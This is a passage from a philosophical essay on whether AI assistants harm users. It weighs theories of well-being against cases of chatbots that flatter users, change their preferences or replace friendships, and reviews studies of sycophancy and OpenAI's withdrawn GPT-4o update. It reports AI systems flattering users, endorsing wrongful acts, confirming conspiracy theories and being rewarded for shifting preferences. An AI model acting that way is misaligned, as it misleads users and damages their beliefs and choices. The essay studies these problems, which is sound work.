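The real-time rule resembles Hare's. Carroll and colleagues illustrate its weakness with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one scores −100, and each later one scores +100. If doing nothing scores 0, converting him gives a higher total score from the third step onwards. They also prove a more general result for simple cases with two sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. A system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the user's long-run average score can be higher after it than it ever could be without it.

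A system that counted all of Ines's evenings would have no such reason to change her, since 7 is less than 8. But a chatbot company may collect ratings only for the evenings she spends with its product, so it would see her score rise from 3 to 7.

Carroll and colleagues show that using the initial preferences can also go badly wrong, even though the system then gains nothing by making Ines easier to please. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. Updating the preferences now and then may not help, because a user the system has already changed may ask for more of the same.

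The final-reward rule is closest to a common way of training chatbots. Developers ask people to compare answers, train a preference model to predict their choices, and then reward the chatbot for answers that this model scores highly. People compare the answers after reading them, so they can prefer an answer because it influenced their judgement. Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users more than the facts warrant, can arise this way.

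ParetoUD is the most cautious rule. It allows a policy only if every set of preferences the user could come to have ranks it at least as high as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, it rules out any policy if another is better by one set of preferences and at least as good by the rest. Carroll and colleagues say this ensures no harm to any "self". However, the rule compares policies with the system doing nothing, so an assistant that helped Owen and also flattered him could pass.

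They conclude that every rule either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also note that changing the story while keeping the mathematics the same can make an influence look desirable. For example, suppose a music course lowers a student's enjoyment of pop from 8 to 4 and raises his enjoyment of opera from 3 to 7. The numbers are the same as in Ines's case, but few people would say the course harmed him. Any real difference between the two cases must lie in how the preferences changed or in what they are for.

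### Weighing past and present selves

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats the decision somewhat like a group decision, in which a person's past, present and future selves each have a say. If w is the weight on Ines's old preferences and 1 − w the weight on her new ones, the value of the move is:

−5w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 8w

The move harms her if the old preferences get more than three eighths of the weight. With equal weights, she loses 1. Weighting gives neither self a veto and makes clear what people disagree about, but it doesn't determine what the weights should be. It also assumes that an 8 before the change means the same as an 8 after it.

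It seems better to ask separately whether the change in Ines's preferences harmed her and whether reversing it would harm her now, because the answer to both could be yes. A company might argue for weighting her new preferences heavily because she has to live with them, but this would reward the company for a change it caused. Giving them no weight would also be wrong, because taking the chatbot away tomorrow would deprive her of something she really wants.

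In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that this kind of weighing overlooks the practical unity that makes someone a single person. They object more broadly to what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems follow human values. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences shouldn't be the basic target of alignment. Serving informed preferences works when people are only learning facts or discovering what they like. But when someone's values themselves change, neither the old preferences nor the new ones are necessarily better informed.

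Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that the people who rate chatbot answers usually judge them by a standard such as helpfulness, not by what would be best for their own lives. Someone who holds a preference-based account of well-being can accept that ratings are therefore poor evidence of what people want, and still think that getting what they want is good for them. The argument about changing values is harder to answer, because it leaves open which wants determine how well someone is doing.

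They propose instead aligning a general-purpose assistant with an ideal of good assistance. A good assistant would help Ines reflect and let her values develop in acceptable ways, without manipulating her. This is sensible, but it relies on a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable changes that the preferences themselves don't provide.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects their agency or shapes what they come to want. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that a change in preferences may deserve more weight when it reflects careful deliberation over the available information. That standard would give less weight to a preference Ines picked up through habit, but it wouldn't settle her case if she had thought carefully both before and after the change.

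### What the account implies for the three users

Owen wants a business with enough customers. If the assistant's flattery leads him to start one that has too few, it harms him compared with candid advice, even if he enjoys the struggle. Whether the flattery harms him before anything goes wrong depends on why he wanted an honest opinion, because most desire theorists count only desires for things people want for their own sake. If he wanted honesty only to help the business succeed, the flattery doesn't harm him until the plan fails, but if he also wanted not to be deceived, whatever the outcome, it harms him as soon as he receives it.

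Whether the chatbot harms Ruth depends on what she wants from her evening talks. If she wants pleasant conversation, she gets it. If she wants someone to care about her and wrongly believes that the chatbot does, her desire is unfulfilled, but the chatbot harms her in this respect only if she would otherwise have found that care, perhaps from her sister. If months of use have also made her want her sister's company less, she is in Ines's position, and the account does not settle whether she is harmed until someone decides whose preferences count. A further doubt arises if she has settled for the chatbot only because she had few other options.

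Farid's new opinion is not itself a harm if the assistant's phrasing gave him reasons that he would still accept after thinking them over. If he merely absorbed the wording, his old and new opinions differ on whether the letter was worth sending, and neither is better informed. His stronger complaint is that he wanted to make up his own mind and didn't. A user who doesn't care where his opinions come from isn't harmed in this way.

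## The view that some losses are harms whatever the person feels or wants

A user who doesn't care where his opinions come from may still lose something when a writing assistant supplies them. An objective-list account allows this, because it doesn't require him to mind the loss. Parfit, who gave the theory its name, contrasts it with preference-based accounts, on which deception is bad for people because they don't want it. An objective-list theorist thinks people don't want to be deceived because deception is bad for them. Nagel similarly argues that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed.

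### Lists, capacities and capabilities

Parfit's examples of bad things include betrayal, manipulation, slander and deception, all of which can happen without the person noticing. He didn't offer a complete list, and later writers have tried to say exactly which goods belong on it. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, holds that several basic goods benefit people directly, and he doesn't look for an underlying feature they share. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, argues for five goods, and Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes six. The legal philosopher John Finnis had already defended a list of seven in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980).

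| Author | Things that are good for people |
|---|---|
| Finnis | Life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness, religion |
| Parfit (examples) | Moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge, awareness of true beauty |
| Rice | Loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement, pleasure |
| Hooker | Friendship, important knowledge, autonomy, significant achievement, pleasure |
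| Fletcher | Achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue |

A list can name the goods without explaining what makes them good. Fletcher compares this to the Ten Commandments, which state which acts are wrong, whereas the divine-command theory tries to explain why. Perfectionism offers an explanation, which is that a life goes well when the person develops and exercises the capacities characteristic of human beings, such as reasoning and acting on plans. Thomas Hurka, its best-known recent defender, also uses it to rank goods. Hooker reports that Hurka argues that long and difficult achievements matter more than narrow and easy ones, and that knowledge which explains a lot matters more than isolated facts. A perfectionist might therefore worry about an assistant that does all of Owen's planning for him, even if it plans well. The theory's weak point is that people are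 also characteristically capable of cruelty, so its defenders have to say which capacities count.

The capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum focuses on what people are able to do and be, partly because people may adjust their wants to poor options. In Sen's example, someone fasting may eat as little as someone starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat more. Nussbaum's ten central capabilities include bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with other people, and play. She presents them mainly as what a just society owes its members, so they aren't a full theory of well-being. If Ruth's sister would gladly talk to her any evening, Ruth has the capability for that relationship, but an objective-list theorist would say she has the good itself only if they keep the relationship up.

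### The case for losses nobody minds

Rabenberg's injured genius is a hard case for both of the other accounts. If she is as cheerful as before, and satisfies her smaller ambitions as fully as she would have satisfied her larger ones, it is difficult to show that her experience is worse or that she gets less of what she wants. An objective-list theorist can point to the discoveries she will never make or understand.

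A similar loss can come about without an injury. Imagine a man who thinks he is a gifted poet because a chatbot praises every poem he shows it, though the poems are bad. He enjoys writing them, has no wish to publish, and sincerely says he would rather not know if they were poor. His experience is pleasant and his wants are satisfied, including his wish to remain ignorant, but he still seems to be missing something. On Hooker's view, the man lacks self-knowledge. Hooker ranks self-knowledge above knowledge of general truths in physics or biology, and knowing one's own failings above knowing other people's.

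Hooker decides whether something belongs on the list by imagining two lives that are as similar as possible except that one contains more of it. If the life with more of it seems better for the person living it, he asks whether some other difference could explain why. Suppose two women each write every week to a friend they have never met. The first woman's friend is a person who looks forward to the letters and worries when they are late, while the second's is a program that sends the same replies. Neither woman will ever need practical help from her friend, and neither would mind if the friend were a program. Many people would still judge that the first woman has the better life, and the obvious explanation is that she has a friend.

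This is evidence only for those who share the judgement. A hedonist who sees no difference between the two women has still followed the method correctly, because it relies on the judgement in dispute. Weijers's worry applies here too, since readers may be imagining the day the second woman finds out. Rowland's survey gives the objective-list theorist some support, because most participants preferred reality when the two lives were equally happy, but it didn't cover people who don't care whether their friends are real.

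### What Owen and Farid lose

On Hooker's list, the flattery deprives Owen of important knowledge as soon as he believes it. Unlike on the preference-based account, it doesn't matter whether he wanted honesty for its own sake or only to help the business. How much he loses is less clear, because objective-list theorists disagree about whether false beliefs are bad in themselves. Parfit's examples of things that are bad in themselves include being deceived. Rice argues in *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being* that false beliefs, unhealthy relationships and failed projects don't directly lower anyone's well-being, though they can have bad effects or stand in the way of goods.

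The disagreement affects the choice of baseline. Suppose knowing the truth about his plan would be worth 5 to Owen and having no opinion would be worth 0. If a false belief is bad in itself, we might score it at −3. Flattery then leaves him 8 worse off than a candid assistant would and 3 worse off than having no assistant, assuming he would have stayed undecided without one. On Rice's view, the false belief scores 0, so the losses are 5 and 0. A developer who compares the product with no product could therefore find no loss of knowledge, but one who compares it with a candid design would find a loss on either view.

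Owen may also lose an achievement. He could have spent the three years he gave to a business that was bound to fail on one that might have succeeded. Even honest help can reduce achievement. If difficulty is part of what makes an achievement significant, a plan Owen works out himself is worth more to him as an achievement than a better plan the assistant writes while he watches, though the better plan may well be worth more overall.

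Farid's loss concerns autonomy and self-knowledge. Hooker counts a life as autonomous to the extent that the person has important options, makes choices that reflect her own value judgements, and has considered those judgements at least once. If Jack controls Jill's choices by controlling her value judgements, she lacks autonomy. An assistant that suggests a few phrasings about a congestion charge has far less control than Jack, so the loss to Farid's autonomy looks small, though it could grow if the same assistant helped to form his views on everything. He is also mistaken about why he holds his new opinion, which is a gap in his self-knowledge whether or not he wants to fill it.

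### Whether a chatbot can be half a friend

Ruth's case depends on whether her evenings contain any friendship. Knox and colleagues' definition of "companion" doesn't settle this, because the bond only has to appear mutual to the human, and they take no position on whether the AI gets anything from it. To count as an objective good, a friendship has to actually be mutual. Aristotle's classic account requires that friends wish each other well for the other's sake, and that each knows the other does. Fletcher, too, thinks friendship consists partly of positive attitudes.

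Ruth can certainly feel concern for an AI companion. Knox and colleagues quote a Reddit post by a Replika user who knew their companion was a program but worried about what would happen to it if they were no longer around. The user's concern was real, even if there was nobody to receive it.

If the chatbot has no attitudes of its own, Ruth lacks a companion to whom she matters. A friend would be sorry if she stopped ringing, and Ruth could do the friend some good in return. Friends also have troubles and bad moods. In one of Hooker's examples, Frieda has forgiven her moody, self-deluded friend Markus and stayed interested in him for decades, which Hooker considers a real achievement. Ruth has no chance to do anything comparable for a chatbot that is always available and never difficult.

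She doesn't seem to get even part of a friendship, because one person's goodwill doesn't seem to be half of mutual goodwill. Unrequited love, for example, may contain everything that one partner contributes to a romance, but few people would call it half a romance. She does get attention of a sort, pleasant conversation, and perhaps a better understanding of her own feelings from putting them into words. All of these can count as benefits other than friendship.

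If that is right, Ruth's chatbot harms her with regard to friendship only when it replaces a real friendship. Hooker thinks each good adds less the more of it a life already contains, so the first friendship is worth far more than the tenth. If the chatbot keeps Ruth from the only close relationship she was likely to have, her loss is very large. If she would otherwise have spent those evenings alone, she loses no friendship, and her pleasure in the talks is a gain.

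### Why these goods, and whose?

Critics often complain that any such list is arbitrary. Fletcher replies that every theory of well-being has to end its explanations somewhere. Hedonists can't say much about why pleasure is good for people, and desire theorists have the same trouble with getting what one wants. He even regards hedonism as a list with one item, since it implies that pleasure is good for an ascetic who doesn't want it. This answers the charge that objective-list theorists leave something unexplained that others explain. It helps less with how to weigh six goods against each other, a problem hedonists don't face. Fletcher leaves that question open, though a developer would have to answer it to choose between Ruth's pleasure and her friendships.

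People also suspect that the lists reflect the tastes of their writers, who are mostly philosophers and so may value knowledge highly. The table gives some grounds for this, because the lists have very little in common outside a small core. But the writers do test their lists. Hooker rejects living a morally good life as a separate item partly because people don't feel sorry for those who fail to do so, but do feel sorry for people without friends or autonomy. Fletcher suggests that knowledge doesn't need its own place either, since when it seems to benefit someone, the benefit may come from an achievement or a virtue. He adds that something can be good for you without anyone else being allowed to impose it on you. This leaves open who may decide what counts as flourishing.

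### Goods that leave a person cold

Railton requires that a person's good connect with what attracts them. This leads to the alienation objection, that a list of goods may include things that don't attract the person at all. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* illustrates the objection with Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd to insist that work, family and religion are good for her anyway.

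Many philosophers read Railton as saying that nothing is good for people unless they value it. Fanciullo thinks this condition is too strict. Babies and cats can be well or badly off, although they don't value anything in the relevant sense. An adult whose life is full of enjoyment but who doesn't value it surely has a better life than one who stares blankly at a wall. Fanciullo therefore proposes the weaker condition that a good must come with some positive feeling connected to it, even if the person doesn't value the good.

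Fletcher answers the worry differently, by choosing goods that already include positive attitudes. Nobody can have a friendship or be happy while being wholly indifferent. But this makes his list less useful for identifying harms that users endorse or never notice. The contented poet has pleasure and happiness, and if he never wanted to know how good his poems are, it is hard to say what he lacks, except perhaps the virtue of being willing to face the truth.

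The alienation objection is weak in the cases of the three main users. Owen would be glad of a plan that works, and Ruth enjoyed her friend's company before the friend moved away. The objection is strongest against the claim that the poet would be better off knowing the truth, even if the knowledge would never interest him.

### Goods that must be both worthwhile and wanted

Hybrid theories try to keep what is right in both views by holding that something benefits a person only if it is worth having and the person wants it, enjoys it or takes part in it willingly. Parfit discusses the advantages of such a theory, and Joseph Raz developed an influential version in which well-being consists in the successful and whole-hearted pursuit of worthwhile goals. Whole-heartedness excludes resentment and self-hate, but it doesn't require people to approve, on reflection, of what they are doing.

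On this theory, a user's approval can't turn something worthless into a benefit, so Owen's delight in false praise doesn't make the praise good for him unless it serves some worthwhile goal. But the theory also implies that depriving a user of a good doesn't harm him if he would never have cared about it. The contented poet is therefore not harmed, provided that he would have been just as uninterested in the truth without the chatbot.

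This helps with Ines, whose preferences the chatbot changed. Suppose we multiply how much she values an evening by how worthwhile it is, with friendship rated 1 and chatbot conversation 0.5. Without the chatbot, an evening with friends was worth 8 × 1 = 8. An evening with the chatbot is now worth 7 × 0.5 = 3.5, so she has lost 4.5. If she went back to her friends with her new preferences, she would get 4 × 1 = 4, which is slightly better than staying with the chatbot. If the chatbot had changed her so much that she valued its evenings at 9, she would get 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, which is still less than 8. On Parfit's comparison of strengths, that larger change could turn the loss into a benefit, because 9 is more than 8. The music student moves from 8 to 7 if pop and opera are equally worthwhile, and a little extra value in learning to hear something new would make up the difference.

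All of this depends on the figure of 0.5. If the figure were 1, Ines would lose only 1, as she did under the rule that counts her preferences at each step. The hybrid theory explains why her case differs from the student's, but only by relying on a judgement about how much talking to a chatbot is worth, which can't be derived from the numbers.

Hooker objects that requiring a good to be both worthwhile and wanted leaves out real benefits. Suppose Ajay starts having a drink he savours before bed each night. It serves none of his goals, but he seems slightly better off for it. Raz disagrees because he thinks such pleasures add to well-being only when they fit into what a person is set on doing. Hooker also describes a woman who resents a relationship for years and eventually realises that it is one of the most significant things in her life. He thinks it was good for her all along, and would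 have been even if she had never realised this. These examples are persuasive, and they suggest that a good is better when it is both worthwhile and wanted, but can still benefit someone when it isn't both.

### Lists in AI research

AI researchers have begun to use such lists, usually without settling which theory supports them. Knox and colleagues trace the harms of AI companions to a set of fundamental harms, citing a philosopher for nearly every one. The set includes reduced emotional well-being (Mill), deception and reduced autonomy (Kant), lower-quality human relationships (Aristotle), less connection with the physical world (Nozick), reduced social belonging (Iris Marion Young), and death (Nagel). They also include injustice and unequal well-being, and they list reduced resources and reduced human influence on people because of their effects.

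They arrived at this working set through informal research and discussion, and they take no stance on whether each item is bad in itself. That is sensible for a study meant to suggest hypotheses, but the citations don't justify the list. Mill, for example, thought that only happiness was good in itself, and would have accepted most of the other items only for their effects on happiness. The list also goes beyond well-being, since injustice is closer to a wrong and inequality is not a loss to any one person. And it defines deception as wilful misrepresentation, so if Owen's assistant flatters him without intending anything, the list may not cover his false belief.

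An early attempt to make such goods precise is London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, who adapt the capability approach. They represent what a person manages to do and be, which they call functionings, as

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x stands for a person's resources, s for the conditions of her society, c for her own characteristics, and f for how she uses her resources. Her freedom, Q, is the set of combinations of functionings she could reach by choosing different resources and uses. A chatbot adds to Ruth's x and so adds pleasant midnight conversation to Q. If months of using it make her too shy to ring people, it has also changed her c, and Q may no longer include evenings with her sister. Asking her how she liked last night's conversation would not reveal any options she has lost.

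London and Heidari let the functionings that matter vary with the setting instead of giving a fixed list of goods. For an older person in care, they might include social contact. They argue that everyone has a claim to a basic minimum in each distinct area of life, because people can't form and pursue plans of their own without it. They also refuse to put everything on a single scale, which would let a large gain in convenience offset the loss of something basic. The minimum is objective, but above it the standard depends largely on the person, because a system really assists people only if it helps them with plans that matter to them.

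Two proposals from 2026 call for training models to benefit people as well as to avoid harming them. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call for AI systems that actively support human flourishing. Drawing on survey research, they count health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships as parts of flourishing. They describe hedonic, desire-based, objective-list and perfectionist theories of well-being but decline to choose between them, because they expect the elements to support one another. For instance, developing virtues helps people reach meaningful goals, which makes them satisfied and happy.

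That may often be true, but the contented poet and the injured genius are difficult cases because they are happy but lack other goods. Laukkonen and colleagues also want users to decide for themselves what flourishing means, which is hard to reconcile with treating close relationships as good for people who don't want them. Their argument that the existing safety rules also contain values is stronger. Refusing to help build a bomb is uncontroversial, but helping to optimise a factory farm also reflects a moral position, even if nobody wrote it down. They also want training data to draw on ethical traditions from many cultures, so that models don't simply absorb the outlook of AI researchers in San Francisco.

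Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the narrower proposal that every provider should offer at least one mode trained for long-term well-being, for users who choose it. The outcomes they would measure include less regret, steady progress towards goals, better self-regulation, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. They mention Aristotle and Nussbaum but do not commit to a philosophical doctrine. They argue that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete and sometimes misleading guide when people ask for help with their lives. For example, a model might keep telling a user that a romantic interest is probably just busy. Each answer is comforting and may be reasonable, but after several weeks the user has put off looking honestly at the situation. Anderson and colleagues suggest following up with users and rewarding whole conversations that lead to greater clarity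 or less regret.

Such a model would better serve users who eventually find out what happened. But people can't regret a loss they never discover, so the contented poet would report no regret. He would probably also score well on the questionnaires that Anderson and colleagues recommend, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Of the outcomes they name, more accurate beliefs is the most likely to reveal his loss, but someone else would have to read his poems to measure how accurate his beliefs are.

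## Flattery, and whether users' approval would survive the facts

The contented poet and Owen would both give their chatbots high ratings. But Owen approves because he thinks the praise is an honest assessment, and the informed version of the preference-based account goes by what he would want if he knew the facts. Researchers can't easily wait three years to ask him again. Advice about quarrels is easier to study because it can change how people see a quarrel within minutes.

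### Siding with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. A model is socially sycophantic when it affirms users' actions, views or self-image, not just their factual claims. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", it contradicts what she said but still flatters her.

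The researchers gave 11 models three sets of prompts and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so much more often. Another 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The last set contained 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, and the models endorsed 47 per cent of them.

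Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, but this figure seems to be an average of gaps in percentage points. On the general requests, the models endorsed users about 87 per cent of the time, which is 48 points higher than the human rate and more than twice as often.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, and registered their analysis plans in advance. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum, without knowing that forum users had blamed the person they were playing, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical model over eight turns of live chat. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the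 right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right, sycophantic v critical | Willing to repair, sycophantic v critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | 62% higher (2.04 points) | 28% lower (1.45 points) |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher (1.53 points) | 21% lower (1.03 points) |
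| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher (1.04 points) | 10% lower (0.49 points) |

Judging from the live-chat figures, people who talked to the critical model rated how right they were at about 4.2 on average, close to the midpoint of the scale, while people who talked to the sycophantic model averaged about 5.2. The groups differed less in their willingness to repair, by half a point.

Participants still preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated these replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and trusted the model more. In the live chat, they were also 13 per cent more willing to return to the model with similar questions.

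### What the approval rests on

Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which is the study's best evidence that their approval depended on a mistake. Someone who values a reply because it seems impartial has less reason to value it once she learns that the model would probably have taken her side anyway.

Owen is in a similar position. Suppose that half of all business plans are good, and that a candid adviser praises 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. The adviser's praise raises the chance that a plan is good from 50 per cent to 82 per cent (45 in 55). A flattering assistant praises 90 per cent of the good plans and 85 per cent of the bad ones, so its praise raises the chance only to 51 per cent (45 in 87.5). Owen reacts to the assistant's praise as if it came from the candid adviser. He could correct this by learning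 how readily the assistant gives praise, without learning anything more about his town.

Participants whom Cheng and colleagues told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower than those who thought a person had written it, but the reply affected their judgement of the dispute just as much. A warning could therefore reduce people's approval of flattery without reducing its effect on them.

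A more direct test would show participants the same model's reply to the other party in the dispute, then ask them to rate their own reply again. If the model had told both sides they were right, many people would presumably lower their ratings. Others might not mind, because they had wanted support and never expected a verdict. Participants in these experiments didn't see how the model treated anyone else, so we can't tell from their ratings which group they belong to.

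### Compared with which adviser?

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. Without that condition, we can't tell how far the sycophantic model made people too sure of themselves and how far the critical one made them doubt themselves. The study supports the claim that users were more confident than they would have been with a critical model. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that uncritical affirmation might leave people worse off than no advice at all. That is plausible, but testing it would require a group who got no advice.

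Using Reddit's verdicts as the standard also has limits. The voters know only the poster's side of the story, and their judgements may reflect the norms of their community. Cheng and colleagues got similar results using the judgements of paid online workers, which gives the verdicts some support. But the disputes in the live chat came from participants' own lives, and no forum had voted on them. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and if the sycophantic model made them more confident of that, it made their beliefs more accurate.

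In a July 2026 letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the study's experiments establish a causal effect but questions the human baseline it uses. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes the letter's main points, which are that people flatter each other too, and that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect how people talk in real life. Meng also worries that a less sycophantic model would seem less empathetic and pleasant to use.

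Cheng and colleagues replied under the same title, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that the right comparison depends on the AI's role. People use the same system as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider, and they expect different amounts of agreement in each role. The study compared the models with people who had no stake in the dispute because users often see AI as neutral. Whether close friends would have been more or less critical remains unknown.

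This reply seems right, and it explains why flattery from a chatbot can mislead people more than flattery from a friend. If Owen's sister says his plan is brilliant, he knows that she loves him and can discount her praise. He has no such reason to discount the assistant's. Cheng and colleagues found that people who saw the adviser as more objective were more affected by its flattery.

The experiment on style partly addresses the worry about empathy. Whether the wording was warm and informal or cold and mechanical didn't affect how far participants thought they were in the right. A model can therefore be kind to users without endorsing what they did. Some users will still experience disagreement as a lack of sympathy, however kindly the model puts it.

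### What happens when users act

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar effects outside the laboratory. They used Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it during a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product with its own models.

They count a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first when she doesn't really think they matter more, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her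 position.

This definition combines an objective standard with a personal one. Someone with a false belief counts as disempowered even if she likes having it, whereas her judgements and actions only have to match her own values. Sharma and colleagues say they chose these conditions because failing any of them can lead people to do things they later regret. That reason fits a preference-based account, but it leaves out some people the definition covers, such as the contented poet, who will never regret anything. An objective-list theorist would say that the definition is right to include him and that the reason is too narrow.

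Transcripts rarely show what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower. Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 per cent. The most common way of distorting beliefs was sycophantic validation, and the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling.

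Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average, whether the potential disempowerment concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

The pattern changed when a transcript showed signs that the potential had become real. Ratings were well below average if a user seemed to have acted against her values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't hers. In the typical case of action, a user sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then told Claude that "it wasn't me" or that she should have trusted her intuition. But when users had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them, their ratings stayed above average. Some of these users had lost money or damaged relationships because of conspiracy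 theories that Claude had confirmed, and most of them still believed the theories.

The reversal shows that some approval doesn't survive acting on the advice and seeing the results, but it doesn't show how much. The researchers often identified the regretted cases by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. These cases also leave out users who acted on the advice and were happy with the result, as well as those who regretted it and never went back to tell Claude.

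The high ratings from users with false beliefs are even weaker evidence of what an informed person would approve of. These users still approved because they hadn't learned the facts, so their approval was never tested. Owen would be among them until his business failed, and perhaps for longer if he blamed the failure on the weather.

Thumbs ratings have other weaknesses as evidence of what people want. Most people never give them, and those who do may have had unusually good or bad conversations. A rating applies to the whole conversation, so a user might click thumbs up for the clear writing rather than the flattery. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. Even so, if users had found this kind of influence obvious and unpleasant, their ratings should have been lower.

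### From approval to training

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, soon after releasing it because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training for the update had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

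Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving acceptably, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later called the release "the wrong call" and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block future launches.

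In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not say in either statement how many of the users who liked the update later changed their minds, so the episode is weak evidence about informed approval. But it shows that ratings can lead a developer to release a model it finds unacceptable a few days later.

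Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model, which stands in for human raters during training, would push an assistant in the same direction. They used Claude to write 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. For each one, they generated 32 replies and had another model mark the disempowering ones. They then used best-of-N sampling, which keeps whichever of N replies the preference model scores highest. If the preference model favours disempowering replies, they should become more common among the kept replies as N grows.

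The share of disempowering replies hardly changed. Anthropic had trained the preference model to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model was less favourable to disempowering replies than the thumbs ratings might suggest, but it didn't eliminate them. The result is imprecise because the model that marked the replies was inconsistent. It sometimes marked two replies with the same advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". The true effect could therefore be larger than the measured one.

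### Whether some flattery is good for people

The philosophers Cody Turner and Nir Eisikovits argued in 2026 that AI sycophancy is harmful. A strong case for this doesn't have to depend on a user's plan failing. People learn of their mistakes partly from how others react, and a system that reacts warmly to everything takes away this information while appearing to provide it. Users then become more confident when they most need to reconsider. This leaves them worse off than a candid system would, whether or not they notice.

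The loss could grow over time. In an article from Stanford (2026), Cheng worries that people will lose the skills they need for difficult social situations. Anat Perry, a psychologist who wrote a commentary on the study, *In defense of social friction* (2026), thinks people learn from such friction. But the experiments lasted a single session, so they can't show whether anyone's skills decline.

The best defence of flattery comes from research on positive illusions. In *Illusion and Well-Being*, Taylor and Brown (1988) reviewed psychological studies and argued that most mentally healthy people think slightly too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic. They thought these illusions help people be happy, care about others and work productively. Cheng and colleagues also note that people benefit from seeing themselves as generous, honourable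 and morally upstanding. If so, a chatbot that gives users a slightly inflated view of themselves might do them good.

Suppose Priya is about to give a wedding speech, and it is too late to change it. A chatbot tells her that the speech is wonderful, she relaxes, and it goes well. The praise wouldn't have calmed her if she had known that the chatbot says this about nearly every speech. But if she finds out the next day, she may still be glad that she didn't know. In that case her approval survives the facts. So endorsement on reflection can sometimes count in favour of flattery, provided we ask whether she approves of having received it and not whether it would still convince her.

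Owen, by contrast, needs realism because he is still deciding and has not yet signed the loan. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995), in *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, found that people were more realistic while weighing up a decision than while planning how to carry one out. An assistant that flatters Owen now removes that realism. Optimism could help him persist with a good plan, but at this stage it makes him more likely to choose a bad one.

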